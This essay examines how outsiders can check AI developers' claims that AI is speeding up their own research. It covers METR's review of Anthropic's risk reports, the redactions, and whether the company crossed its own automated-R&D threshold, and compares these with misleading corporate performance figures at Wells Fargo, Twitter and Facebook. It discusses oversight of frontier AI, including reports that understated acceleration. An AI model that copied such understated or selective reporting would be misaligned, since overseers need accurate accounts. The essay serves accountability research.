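A record that was false when it was fingerprinted will still match its fingerprint. For example, a developer's software might credit Claude with lines that people wrote. The auditor could catch this only by comparing the log with something else, such as the agent's transcript or an interview with the engineer. The more separate systems the developer would need to falsify, the more people would have to cooperate or fail to notice.

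Honest disagreements are likely to be more common than fraud. Suppose an auditor samples work from Anthropic's index and confirms that every document is genuine, but thinks half the tasks at AL4 belong at AL3. By her standard, Claude leads 13% of the work, not 26%. More sampling would not settle which figure is right, because she and the developer disagree about what counts as close direction by a person. The developer could define the boundary more precisely, or publish both a strict figure and a lenient one.

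### The materials-discovery paper

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), appeared to have the kind of company data that the debate about research acceleration lacks. It described 1,018 scientists at a large American company's research laboratory, which had supposedly introduced an AI tool to randomly chosen teams in stages. Scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more prototypes. The random order would have solved much of the attribution problem, and the paper measured discoveries and products rather than opinions. Two of MIT's best-known economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised it.

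In January 2025 a computer scientist raised doubts with them, and they took the matter to MIT. After an internal review, MIT announced in May that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the public archive hosting it. MIT cited student privacy rules and gave no detailed explanation, so the public still doesn't know exactly what was wrong.

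The paper didn't name the company, as is common in studies that use confidential business data, so readers couldn't ask the company whether the experiment had taken place. They could check that the tables agreed with one another and that the method suited the question, but not where the numbers came from. A published fingerprint of the dataset wouldn't have helped, since it would only have shown that the data hadn't changed. Someone needed to contact the laboratory and trace a few records back to real scientists and real materials.

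An AI developer's figures are less doubtful in one respect, because the company certainly exists and many of its employees could notice invented records. But when the company publishes only a percentage, outsiders have even less to examine than the paper's readers did.

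## What did an outside evaluator find when it checked Anthropic's figures?

Anthropic has let one outside evaluator, METR, examine much more than a percentage. In 2026 METR reviewed what two of the company's risk reports said about automated research, the second as part of an eleven-week study of the company's internal data. Anthropic publishes these reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. They set out how likely Anthropic thinks its models are to cause a catastrophe.

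### A missing answer counted as a "no"

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating R&D in any field. In a May review, METR agreed but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen nothing else. It was more persuaded by evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field.

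Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and because people find such questions hard to answer accurately. It also found that Anthropic had counted one respondent's unanswered question as a negative response. If this was the Opus 4.6 survey, which had fewer than 20 respondents, one answer would change the result by more than 5 percentage points. The mistake presumably helped Anthropic's case, since a "no" would suggest that the model couldn't do a researcher's job.

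Anyone with the survey responses could settle that point, but METR's other main objection was to the report's argument. The report concentrated on whether a model could fully automate research. METR pointed out that AI might speed up research substantially long before then. A developer could correctly report that no model can replace its researchers even if its research is moving twice as fast as before.

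METR published one review of the report as first received and another that took account of changes Anthropic was expected to make, so the check probably improved the public text. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says the report still relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see, such as internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic, but it didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

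### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By August, Anthropic was making a claim about speed. Its second risk report, published on 14 August, covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic rated the risk from automated R&D as low, but ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the company as sounding less convinced than before. It also notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too well for the results to show what they couldn't do.

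Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports Anthropic's public claim that AI assistance was making its research significantly faster, though the company didn't yet believe it had doubled the pace.

METR also read a private version of the report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the differences METR found. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

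The public sentence, "significantly faster, but not twice as fast", could be accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it could still mislead someone who took it to mean about 1.5. In the *Spin Doctors* experiment, senders who wanted to look good named a range with the true number at the bottom, whereas here Anthropic's best estimate of the true figure was at the top of the range. A sceptical reader who considered what a developer wanting to look slow would say, and so assumed a figure just under 2, would have been about right.

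We can't tell from this whether Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. A company that thinks its estimate of just under 2 is probably too high can honestly say it doesn't believe it has reached 2. But readers also needed to know how close the estimate was to 2 and how unsure Anthropic was about it. ETV Bharat quotes METR as concluding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

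The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's policy has a threshold at 2. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI R&D among the policy changes since the previous report. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans, by the time it reaches this threshold, to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. Anthropic therefore had a reason to prefer a figure below 2, whether or not this influenced the wording.

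In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned this 113 days later, on 5 November. By then, according to The Indian Express, Anthropic had finished training two more unreleased models. Brinsa argues that a delay like this is now more than slow communication, because outsiders can't oversee an advance they haven't heard about.

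### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

That review was part of a much larger assessment, which METR published on the same day. METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Claude models, mostly for analysing the data.

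thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reproduces METR's summary of what it could examine:

- scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and answers
- the history of improvements in training methods and efficiency
- computing power used for training, and spending on running AI agents
- headcount, and which staff had contributed to which advances
- code counts, staff surveys by team, and internal documents about work that AI had done autonomously
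- about 15 interviews with key staff

The interviews covered topics agreed in advance and left out some particularly sensitive ones. Anthropic also refused a few requests for data that it considered too sensitive. METR at least knew which requests Anthropic had refused, while outsiders usually know less about what a company withholds.

This access solved one problem with judging progress from public releases. According to Brinsa, METR could date a model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, even if the public never could. But METR worked from records and interviews. It neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it could analyse their scores but not repeat the tests.

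These are the main figures it published:

| Figure | What it describes | How certain it is |
|---|---|---|
| About 2× | Pace of improvement on well-specified tasks in October 2026, against March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.3× or 3× would not have surprised METR |
| 1.9× | Growth of Anthropic's capability index since October 2025, against the earlier rate | 95% confidence interval of 1.5× to 2.8× |
| 1.1× to 2.9× | The same ratio under other assumptions | Most of the alternatives fit about equally well |
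| 1.4× | The ratio with models from all developers included | METR gives two explanations for the lower figure |
| About 80% | AI's share of the current acceleration | A guess, with substantial uncertainty |
| 12× | How much faster Anthropic's staff thought AI made them at their own work | Very weak evidence |

The first figure was METR's overall judgement, which also drew on evidence it couldn't publish. Most but not all of the team agreed with it.

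The whole confidence interval for the index is well above 1, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR's answer also changed with its assumptions about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed.

The speedup depends on how much harder each task is than the last, which nobody can measure directly. Suppose models learn to do ten more tasks in each of two years. If every task is harder than the last by the same amount, progress was equally fast in both years. If the gaps in difficulty are twice as wide among the second ten tasks, progress was twice as fast in the second year. When METR tried other assumptions, it got anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling.

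METR got 1.4 when it included all developers' models, which is another reason for caution. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was and count against the estimate of 1.9. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which might only mean that scores from different companies aren't comparable.

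METR's estimate may also be too low. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report's opening, gives several reasons. Some growth rates had risen further in the most recent data, automating more research tasks could speed progress again, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than models' effects in the real world.

The public evidence supports some acceleration much more strongly than a doubling. METR may have had good reasons to settle on about 2, but a reader can't derive that figure from the index alone.

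### How much of it was AI?

METR was most confident in ruling out faster growth in Anthropic's training computing power as the cause of the acceleration. That computing power was still increasing, but it had been increasing before October 2025 too, so it couldn't explain why progress sped up. An outsider without METR's access couldn't have ruled out this explanation.

METR thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, and that AI's contribution had grown since. By October 2026 it guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI. According to Brinsa, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

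The 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace. If progress is twice as fast as before, each year brings an extra year's worth of progress at the old pace. AI accounts for 0.8 of that extra year, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. (If the causes multiply instead of adding, the figure is $2^{0.8}$, or about 1.74.) METR's central figures therefore imply that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled but that AI alone had not quite doubled it. This is compatible with the company's statement in September that it had seen no sustained doubling attributable to AI. METR's range is also compatible with the opposite statement, because at its upper end, where progress had tripled, AI alone would have made progress about 2.6 times as fast.

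Most of this help came from AI assisting people. METR understood that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although staff described early "signs of life".

### The Slack polls

If Anthropic's staff were right about how much AI sped them up, METR's estimate of a factor of 2 looks far too low. In informal polls on the company's Slack, staff used emoji reactions to report how much faster AI made them. In October, those using the most capable internal model reported an average factor of about 12, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

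Both figures could be right because they measure different things. Under Greenblatt's rough formula, researchers would have to be about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of R&D with no change in computing power. They would reach 3.5 if AI gave them a 12-fold speedup on tasks that used to take 78% of their time and no help with the rest. The poll would then be accurate about the tasks people had in mind when they voted.

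The 12-fold gain can't apply to all of the researchers' work if METR is even roughly right. By the same formula, a 12-fold gain in every researcher's output would make R&D about 3.9 times as fast, which is beyond the range that METR said would not surprise it. The formula is too rough for this to be a strong test, but METR gave the polls very little weight anyway.

METR said that interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress. The same responses would probably also have been consistent with a speedup of 1.5 or 3 times, so they give the estimate little support.

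### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks it had. She was giving her own opinion and had seen only the public version of the assessment. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions in the July version of Anthropic's policy. The company must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

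METR's central figures seem to meet both conditions if "attributable to AI" means mostly attributable, but they fall slightly short if AI must account for the whole doubling. The baselines also differ, because METR compared October 2026 with March 2024 to October 2025, a period it warned may have been unusually slow for Anthropic, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic had earlier sustained a rate 20% faster than METR's baseline, a doubling by METR's measure would be only 1.67 times that rate.

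Anthropic itself was moving towards Cotra's view. She quotes its share-sale filing from the same week, which said that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. The public heard "not yet" in August and "imminently" in November, and then heard from METR that the company might have crossed the threshold by the middle of July. METR's range is so wide that I doubt anyone could say on which day the company crossed it. A policy that attaches duties to a factor of 2 needs a rule for estimates such as 1.97 with a large margin of error, because otherwise the company will decide for itself whether it has met the threshold.

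### What Anthropic redacted

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

METR kept the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on them. It could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than silent deletion because readers at least know where the gaps are. But METR found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

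Rodriguez writes that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, and thezvi writes that it redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR found no convincing sign that a lack of data, computing power or new methods would hold back progress over the next 12 months. But it wasn't confident, because it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times as it got more information, and readers can't check which information led to those changes.

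Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for the company's scaling policy, defended them in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces. He accepted that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right trade-off, but said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

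The argument is reasonable for a description of a new training method, which a rival could copy. It is weaker for a fact such as how many people joined the research team, which might help readers judge AI's share of the speedup without teaching a competitor much. Anthropic hasn't said exactly what it removed, so nobody outside can tell how much was of each kind. The safety and commercial reasons also favour the same redactions, so the redactions don't show which reason mattered more.

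METR was able to tell the public that Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration, which counts against the simplest version of the suspicion that Anthropic removed whatever made it look bad. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares later that month, and investors might be pleased to hear that its models were improving twice as fast. The finding could help the share sale even though it embarrassed the people who write Anthropic's risk reports, so its publication is a poor test of whether Anthropic would have let METR publish something that hurt it with investors.

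Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined a different part of the August report for METR in a smaller October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They had worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they probably had fewer secrets to reveal. A company that shares more will usually want to redact more, so the number of redactions is a bad measure of its openness.

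thezvi would have liked fewer redactions but was willing to accept them as the price of the assessment. He also supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the evidence. In his view, METR was implying that the evidence it couldn't publish made an even stronger case than the evidence it could. METR's own description is less dramatic. It wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit it together. Readers therefore shouldn't assume that the hidden evidence would settle the matter.

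### Hard information for whom?

METR made some of Anthropic's unverifiable claims verifiable, but mainly to itself. It could compare the private risk report with the public one, so the difference between them is about as verifiable as a finding can be. It could also compare the growth of training compute before and after October 2025. The estimate of 1.9 is a little less verifiable, because METR could check the calculation but relied on Anthropic for the scores of models that it hadn't run.

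Even after eleven weeks with Anthropic's records, METR couldn't verify the judgement that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, because it had no baseline for research without AI. The headline figure of about 2 combines soft judgements like this one with harder evidence, so Bertomeu and Marinovic's warning about adding hard and soft information together applies to it.

Readers who trust METR can treat its harder findings as checked, even without seeing the evidence, but readers who doubt METR learn much less and can't use the public report to resolve that doubt. METR acknowledges that its report does not achieve "transparency of evidence" and that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

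There are some reasons to rely on METR's assessment. The group disclosed its terms, reported disagreement within its team and criticised the company that had given it access. According to thezvi, the team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so it probably wasn't just confirming what it already believed, though thezvi criticises this as a sign that METR had been slow to notice what the companies were already saying. But none of this would help readers detect an honest mistake in how METR interpreted evidence that only it and Anthropic have seen.

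McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace in the weeks after METR's report, including where it stood against its scaling policy. If that analysis gave a central estimate, a range and a baseline, readers could compare them with METR's figures. They would learn more from a disagreement than from another statement that the speedup was above or below 2, because Anthropic and METR would have to explain which evidence they read differently.

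## What happened when companies reported unaudited performance figures to investors?

For decades, companies have given investors unaudited operating figures, such as a website's daily users or sales growth at established shops, which investors call key performance indicators (KPIs). The share of code that AI writes is one such figure, and a research speedup would be another if a developer published it every quarter. Some KPIs have misled people badly, but investors still seem to learn a lot from them.

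### What an auditor does with a KPI

Accounting rules define revenue, public companies must report it, and auditors test it against records such as contracts and invoices. But most key performance indicators (KPIs) have no common definition, and companies largely choose which ones to report. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, calls KPIs the "forgotten middle" of company reporting, because efforts to improve standards have focused on adjusted profit figures and on environmental and social measures.

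A KPI often appears in the same annual report as the audited accounts, which can make it look audited too. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American public companies, requires much less checking of KPIs than of the accounts. Under its *AS 2710 ARM Amendment*, an auditor should read the other information in the report and consider whether it is materially inconsistent with the accounts, but has "no obligation to perform any procedures to corroborate" it.

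If an annual report claims 100 million customers who spend an average of $10 each, that implies revenue of $1 billion, so the auditor should notice if the accounts show only $500 million. But the auditor couldn't use the accounts to dispute a claim that AI wrote 90% of the company's code, or a claim that it wrote 9%.

A company can also drop a KPI. Apple announced in 2018 that it would stop reporting how many iPhones it sold. Investors could reasonably be suspicious, because they knew Apple still had the figure. They can't be as sure that an AI developer that reports no speedup figure has one.

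### Wells Fargo's unwanted accounts

Wells Fargo, a large American bank, told investors that selling more products to its existing customers was a key part of its financial success. It supported this with a "cross-sell" ratio, which was the number of accounts and products per household, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *SEC's Investigation into Wells Fargo Concludes with Actions Against Senior Executives*.

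Wells Fargo's cross-selling ratio included accounts that customers didn't need, didn't use or hadn't agreed to. A household with four accounts it wanted and two it didn't know about would count as having six. According to the SEC's *Wells Fargo to Pay $500 Million for Misleading Investors* (2020), the bank opened millions of unauthorised or fraudulent accounts between 2002 and 2016, and publicly promoted its cross-selling from 2012 to 2016.

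The Wealth Advisor's *SEC Charges Wells Fargo Executives, Including Former CEO, For Misleading Investors* describes an October 2013 report in the *Los Angeles Times* that the bank had fired about 30 employees over alleged cheating on sales goals. The newspaper later found that staff had ordered credit cards without customers' permission and forged signatures. But the head of the business kept publicly endorsing the ratio until mid-2016, according to the SEC's complaint against her.

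In February 2020 Wells Fargo agreed to pay $500 million for misleading investors, as part of a $3 billion settlement with the SEC and the Department of Justice that also covered its sales practices. That November the SEC (2020) charged two former executives. The former chief executive agreed to pay $2.5 million, and Finextra's *SEC hits former Wells Fargo community bank lead with $3 million fine* reports that the former head of the community bank later agreed to pay $3 million.

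The bank may well have done the arithmetic correctly. To identify the unwanted accounts, an auditor would have had to ask customers whether they wanted them, because those accounts also existed in the bank's systems. Similarly, an AI developer that rewarded its engineers for using AI could accurately report the share of its code written by AI even if much of that code was useless.

### Twitter's linked accounts

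Twitter's main performance measure was its number of monetisable daily active users. These were accounts that logged in on a given day through a paid Twitter product, or through a site or app that could show advertisements (Marketing-Interactive, *Twitter admits to overstating user numbers for 3 years*, 2022).

In March 2019 Twitter began letting people link several accounts so they could switch between them easily. From then until the end of 2021, whenever someone used their main account, Twitter mistakenly counted all the linked accounts as active too. Shacknews' *Twitter (TWTR) Q1 2022 results reveal incorrect mDAU stats* (2022) quotes the company's correction and lists the overcounts, which rose from 1.4 million in the last quarter of 2020 to 1.9 million a year later.

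The Irish Times' *Twitter admits overstating audience figures for three years* (2022) puts the overcount at just below 1% of all users. On a base of roughly 200 million, its increase would have added less than a quarter of a percentage point to that year's growth. But the error began in 2019, so growth for 2019 compared counts that included the error with earlier counts that didn't. Twitter didn't publish corrected figures for 2019 or most of 2020, so investors couldn't work out how much of the 2019 growth was real.

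Twitter disclosed the mistake itself, in its results for the first quarter of 2022. It had made a similar admission in 2017, after overcounting monthly users by 1 to 2 million out of more than 300 million, according to Nairametrics' *Twitter says it inflated user numbers by 1.9 million for 3 years* (2022). The 2022 correction doesn't seem to have led to a fine or settlement. The share price is a poor guide to how much investors cared, because Elon Musk had agreed three days earlier to buy the company for $54.20 a share, the price given in Twitter's statement (reprinted in MyJoyOnline's *Twitter announces first quarter 2022 results*, 2022).

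The company also estimated, after an internal review, that fewer than 5% of its daily users were fake or spam accounts. So its uncertainty about which users were real could have been several times larger than the error it corrected.

### Facebook's missing views

Facebook overstated the average time people spent watching a video because it left views shorter than three seconds out of the calculation (Fortune, 2016). It gave this figure mainly to advertisers, who used it to decide where to spend their money.

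Suppose 100 people start a video, and 45 stop after one second while the other 55 watch for ten. The true average is 5.95 seconds. Leaving out the one-second views raises it to 10 seconds, which is 68% too high. Early reports put the real error at a similar size, 60% to 80%.

The consultancy DisputeSoft dates Facebook's inflated video figures from February 2015 to September 2016 and estimates that they affected 1.35 million advertisers. Benton Institute's *Facebook Reaches Proposed Settlement in Video Measurement Lawsuit* says the problem lasted two years, and reports that Facebook said it had discovered it only a month before announcing it. But advertisers who sued alleged that the company knew or should have known about the error long before fixing it, according to settlement papers quoted in Streaming Media's *Facebook Will Pay $40M Fine for Overstating Video Ad Metrics*. Fortune (2019)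 reports that they also put the inflation at 150% to 900%.

Facebook called the lawsuit meritless but agreed in 2019 to pay $40 million to settle it. MediaPost's *Facebook To Pay $40 Million To Settle Lawsuit Over Inflated Video Metrics* reports that at least $28 million would go to advertisers, in proportion to their spending on video, and up to $12 million to their lawyers. For 1.35 million advertisers, $28 million averages about $21 each. Facebook maintained that the mistake hadn't affected what it charged. Fortune (2017) reports that Facebook had agreed that year to give data about its advertisements to the Media Rating Council, an industry body, for an audit.

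We know about all three cases because somebody discovered them and made them public, so they can't tell us how often KPIs are wrong.

### Do investors learn anything from KPIs?

*Key performance indicators as supplements to earnings* (Givoly, Li and colleagues, 2019) tested whether share prices respond to KPIs, such as barrels of oil produced per day or the percentage of seats an airline fills. It used data on 28 KPIs from 659 companies (airlines, oil and gas companies, drug makers and retailers), mostly between 2005 and 2016.

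A KPI contains news only if it differs from what people expected, so the researchers compared each figure with analysts' forecasts. They sorted the differences, or surprises, into thirds from worst to best and looked at each company's share price over the three days around the announcement. They also allowed for surprises in profit and revenue, which companies usually announce at the same time. For each industry, they used the three KPIs that analysts followed most.

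Shares of companies in the best third on KPIs did 2.7 percentage points better than those in the worst third. The equivalent gap was 5.4 points for profit and 2.2 points for revenue, so investors responded to unaudited KPIs about as much as they did to audited revenue. The result held in every industry except pharmaceuticals. But only 8 of the 28 individual KPIs had a statistically detectable effect once the researchers allowed for profit and revenue, even by a fairly lenient standard.

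They then read more than 1,300 annual reports to see how retailers calculated same-store sales growth, which compares this year's sales with last year's at shops open in both years. Retailers differ on how long a shop must have been open to count. The most common minimum was 12 months, but some used 24. The annual report gave no details of the calculation in 14% of cases, and about 10% of the rest had changed the method since the previous year.

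Investors responded much more strongly when retailers explained their method. The gap between good and bad surprises was 4.8 percentage points when the retailer gave details and 1.4 when it gave none. Investors also responded more strongly to retailers with stricter definitions, which left out recently opened shops.

Analysts normally revised their profit forecasts after a surprise in same-store sales, but they made almost no revisions when the retailer had changed how it calculated the figure. Share prices still reacted as strongly as usual. Perhaps analysts noticed the changes and many investors didn't, although retailers that change their methods may differ from others in ways the study couldn't measure.

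Share prices can show that investors found a figure useful, but not that it was accurate. Even Wells Fargo's inaccurate ratio could have moved its share price. The study also covers only KPIs that analysts forecast, which are probably better than average.

*Non-GAAP Earnings* (Black, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) studied the alternative profit figures that companies publish beside those calculated under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the official American rules. The alternative figures often leave out one-off costs. The working-paper version found that companies generally changed how they calculated these figures to make them more informative, contrary to the fear that managers do so to hide poor results.

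Alternative profit figures have an advantage over most KPIs, because American rules require companies to publish the official figure too and show how the two differ. *Do we really know what we think we know about investors' reliance* (Christensen, Lewis-Western and colleagues, 2025) found that investors use the two figures together. They react much more strongly to unexpected income when managers include it in their own figure than when managers leave it out. In 2009, 2010, 2016 and 2018, investors gave less weight to managers' choices about what to exclude. Christensen and colleagues suggest that managers may have more reason to make aggressive exclusions when times are hard.

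### What the SEC asks for

The SEC set out what should accompany a KPI in its *Commission Guidance on Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* (2020). The guidance concerns the part of a company's filings in which managers explain its results. Companies can still choose most of their KPIs, but when they report one, the SEC generally expects them to:

- define it clearly and explain how they calculate it
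- explain why it is useful to investors and how managers use it
- disclose any estimates or assumptions without which it would mislead
- disclose important changes in the calculation, with the reasons and the effect on current and earlier figures

If a change is large enough, the company should consider recalculating its old figures by the new method. WilmerHale's *SEC Provides Guidance on Disclosure of Key Performance Indicators and Metrics* (2020), a law firm's summary, adds that the audit committee should oversee the process and that the company has to follow in full any reporting framework that already covers a metric.

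The part about changes addresses a known abuse. Givoly and colleagues mention that in 2018 the SEC acted against two web hosting and email marketing companies for inflating their subscriber growth by changing what counted as a "paying subscriber".

Following the guidance wouldn't necessarily have prevented the three errors above. It might have helped at Facebook, where a full description of the calculation would have included the fact that it left out short views. Twitter had a clear definition but didn't apply it correctly. Wells Fargo could have defined its ratio precisely and still counted accounts that nobody wanted.

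### A full disclosure of a code share

An AI developer could follow the guidance for the share of its code that AI writes. Here is how an invented company might do so for July to September:

| What the guidance asks for | What the developer might write |
|---|---|
| Definition | The share of lines merged into our main codebase that an AI model wrote. If a person edits a line before we merge it, we count it as human-written. |
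| Calculation | Our coding tools label each line when they save it. Of 12.0 million merged lines, 9.6 million have an AI label (80%) and 1.8 million have a human one. We leave out automatically generated files and scripts that we never merged. |
| Estimates | The other 0.6 million lines have no label, and we count them as human-written. If AI wrote them all, the share would be 85%. |
| Purpose | We use the share to plan code review and computing. It does not measure productivity. |
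| Changes | Until June we measured the share of code changes instead of lines, and reported 55% for April to June. That quarter's share of lines was 74%. This quarter's share of changes is 62%. |

The last row matters most. Without it, a reader who saw 55% and then 80% would conclude that AI's share had risen by 25 percentage points in a quarter, when the rise was only 6 or 7 points by either method. Anthropic's move from lines of code in its June essay to undefined "contributions" in its prospectus is the kind of change that a company should explain in this row.

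The company could do this without revealing how its models work. Publishing totals would reveal how much code it merges, which a competitor might like to know, but it could publish only the percentages.

Wells Fargo's experience suggests adding some evidence that the code was worth having. Suppose that within three months, engineers delete 30% of the AI-written lines and 10% of the rest. The company would have 6.72 million AI-written lines left and 2.16 million others. AI's share would fall only from 80% to 76%, even though more than a quarter of the new code would be gone. Investors would need the deletion rates as well as the share to see that loss.

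### What a speedup figure lacks

A developer could also apply the guidance to a speedup by stating whether the figure measures research output or how fast models improve, naming the baseline period, explaining its method and disclosing any change. Readers could then tell whether a rise from 1.5 to 2 came from faster research or a different baseline, which would be more useful than a claim of "significantly faster" research.

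The difficulty is how much of each figure is estimated. In the hypothetical code disclosure, the unlabelled lines could change the answer by at most 5 percentage points. A speedup is entirely an estimate, and METR's plausible range was 1.3 to 3 even after eleven weeks with Anthropic's records.

Later results also provide a check on most KPIs. For example, a company can't earn advertising revenue from fake users indefinitely. Twitter earned $1.11 billion from advertising in the first quarter of 2022 and reported 229 million daily users, or about $4.85 for each. If half of those users had been fake, each real one would have had to bring in almost $10, and advertisers would probably have noticed that their campaigns were reaching so few people. This check is too crude to detect a 1% error, and it can be slow. Facebook's video figures stayed far too high for well over a year, even though its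 advertisers had money at stake.

Revenue provides no such check on a claimed speedup, because revenue and models can both improve for reasons unrelated to AI's help in research. A claim that AI has doubled the pace of research could be wrong by half, and the company's results could still match investors' expectations.

A developer's claim of faster research would also be hard to correct afterwards. If the developer came to doubt its speedup for 2026, it couldn't run the year again without AI. Twitter, by contrast, could recount its users because it knew which accounts people had linked. Facebook could put the short views back into its average, and investigators could ask Wells Fargo's customers whether they had wanted their accounts.

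## What would make outside attestation of a speedup figure credible?

An auditor has no duty to check the KPIs in an annual report, but a company can hire an accountant to check one separately. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), sets the main international rules for this work. It covers almost anything a company measures apart from its past financial results, so in principle it could cover a research speedup.

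### What an accountant could sign

Suppose a developer announces that AI wrote 80% of the code it merged last quarter. Under the standard, the developer is the responsible party, and its rules for calculating the share, such as what counts as an AI-written line, are the criteria. The accountant gathers evidence and compares the published figure with the one the criteria would produce. She then states in writing whether the figure is free from material misstatement, meaning any error large enough to matter to readers.

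An outside attester can offer two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, she has to examine the developer's controls over the figure, such as by testing the software that labels each line of code, and she gives a positive opinion, such as "80% is fairly stated". For limited assurance, she does less work and concludes only that she found nothing to suggest the figure was materially wrong. A press release could call either one "independent assurance", so readers need the exact wording of the conclusion to tell which she gave.

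The criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to readers. Criteria are reliable if different accountants would get similar answers using them, and neutral if they don't favour a particular result. A rule that let a developer choose its baseline after seeing the ratios would not be neutral. The accountant normally can't accept the job as an assurance engagement if the criteria are unsuitable and the developer won't change them, or if the developer restricts her work so much that she expects to reach no conclusion.

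A developer could also ask an accountant to report findings without giving an opinion, leaving readers to draw their own conclusions. The IAASB's *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020) covers these agreed-upon procedures, in which the accountant carries out steps agreed with the client and reports what she found. She might write, "We drew 59 merged lines at random, compared each label with the agent's transcript, and found two that did not match." This suits a new kind of measurement, because people can count mismatched labels before anyone agrees on how to measure research speed. But the developer helps to choose the steps and could leave out any likely to reveal problems. The accountant has to refuse the job if she knows the steps are wrong for its purpose, though the standard doesn't always require her to be independent of the client.

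These services could cover some parts of a speedup claim much better than others:

| Part of the claim | What an accountant could give an opinion on | What agreed-upon procedures could report | What would still be soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | The share itself, if tools label lines as they save them | Wrong labels in a random sample | Whether the research needed the code |
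| Staff survey | Whether the developer ran it as described and calculated the median correctly | A recount of the answers, including blank ones | Whether the staff were right |
| Capability index | Whether the ratio follows from the published method | The results of rerunning some benchmarks | Whether the method was a good choice |
| AI's share of the speedup | Probably nothing | Which records and interviews the estimate used | The estimate |

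A simple recount would have caught the unanswered question that Anthropic counted as a "no" in its February risk report. The index is harder to attest. METR's ratios for Anthropic differ widely, and an accountant could confirm the arithmetic behind any of them, so her opinion would mean little unless the developer had fixed its method in advance.

No reliable criteria exist for measuring AI's share of the speedup. Anthropic's researchers disagreed about that share, and two accountants probably would too. If randomly chosen staff worked without AI for a month, an accountant could attest to the difference in their output, but not to the effect on the company's research as a whole.

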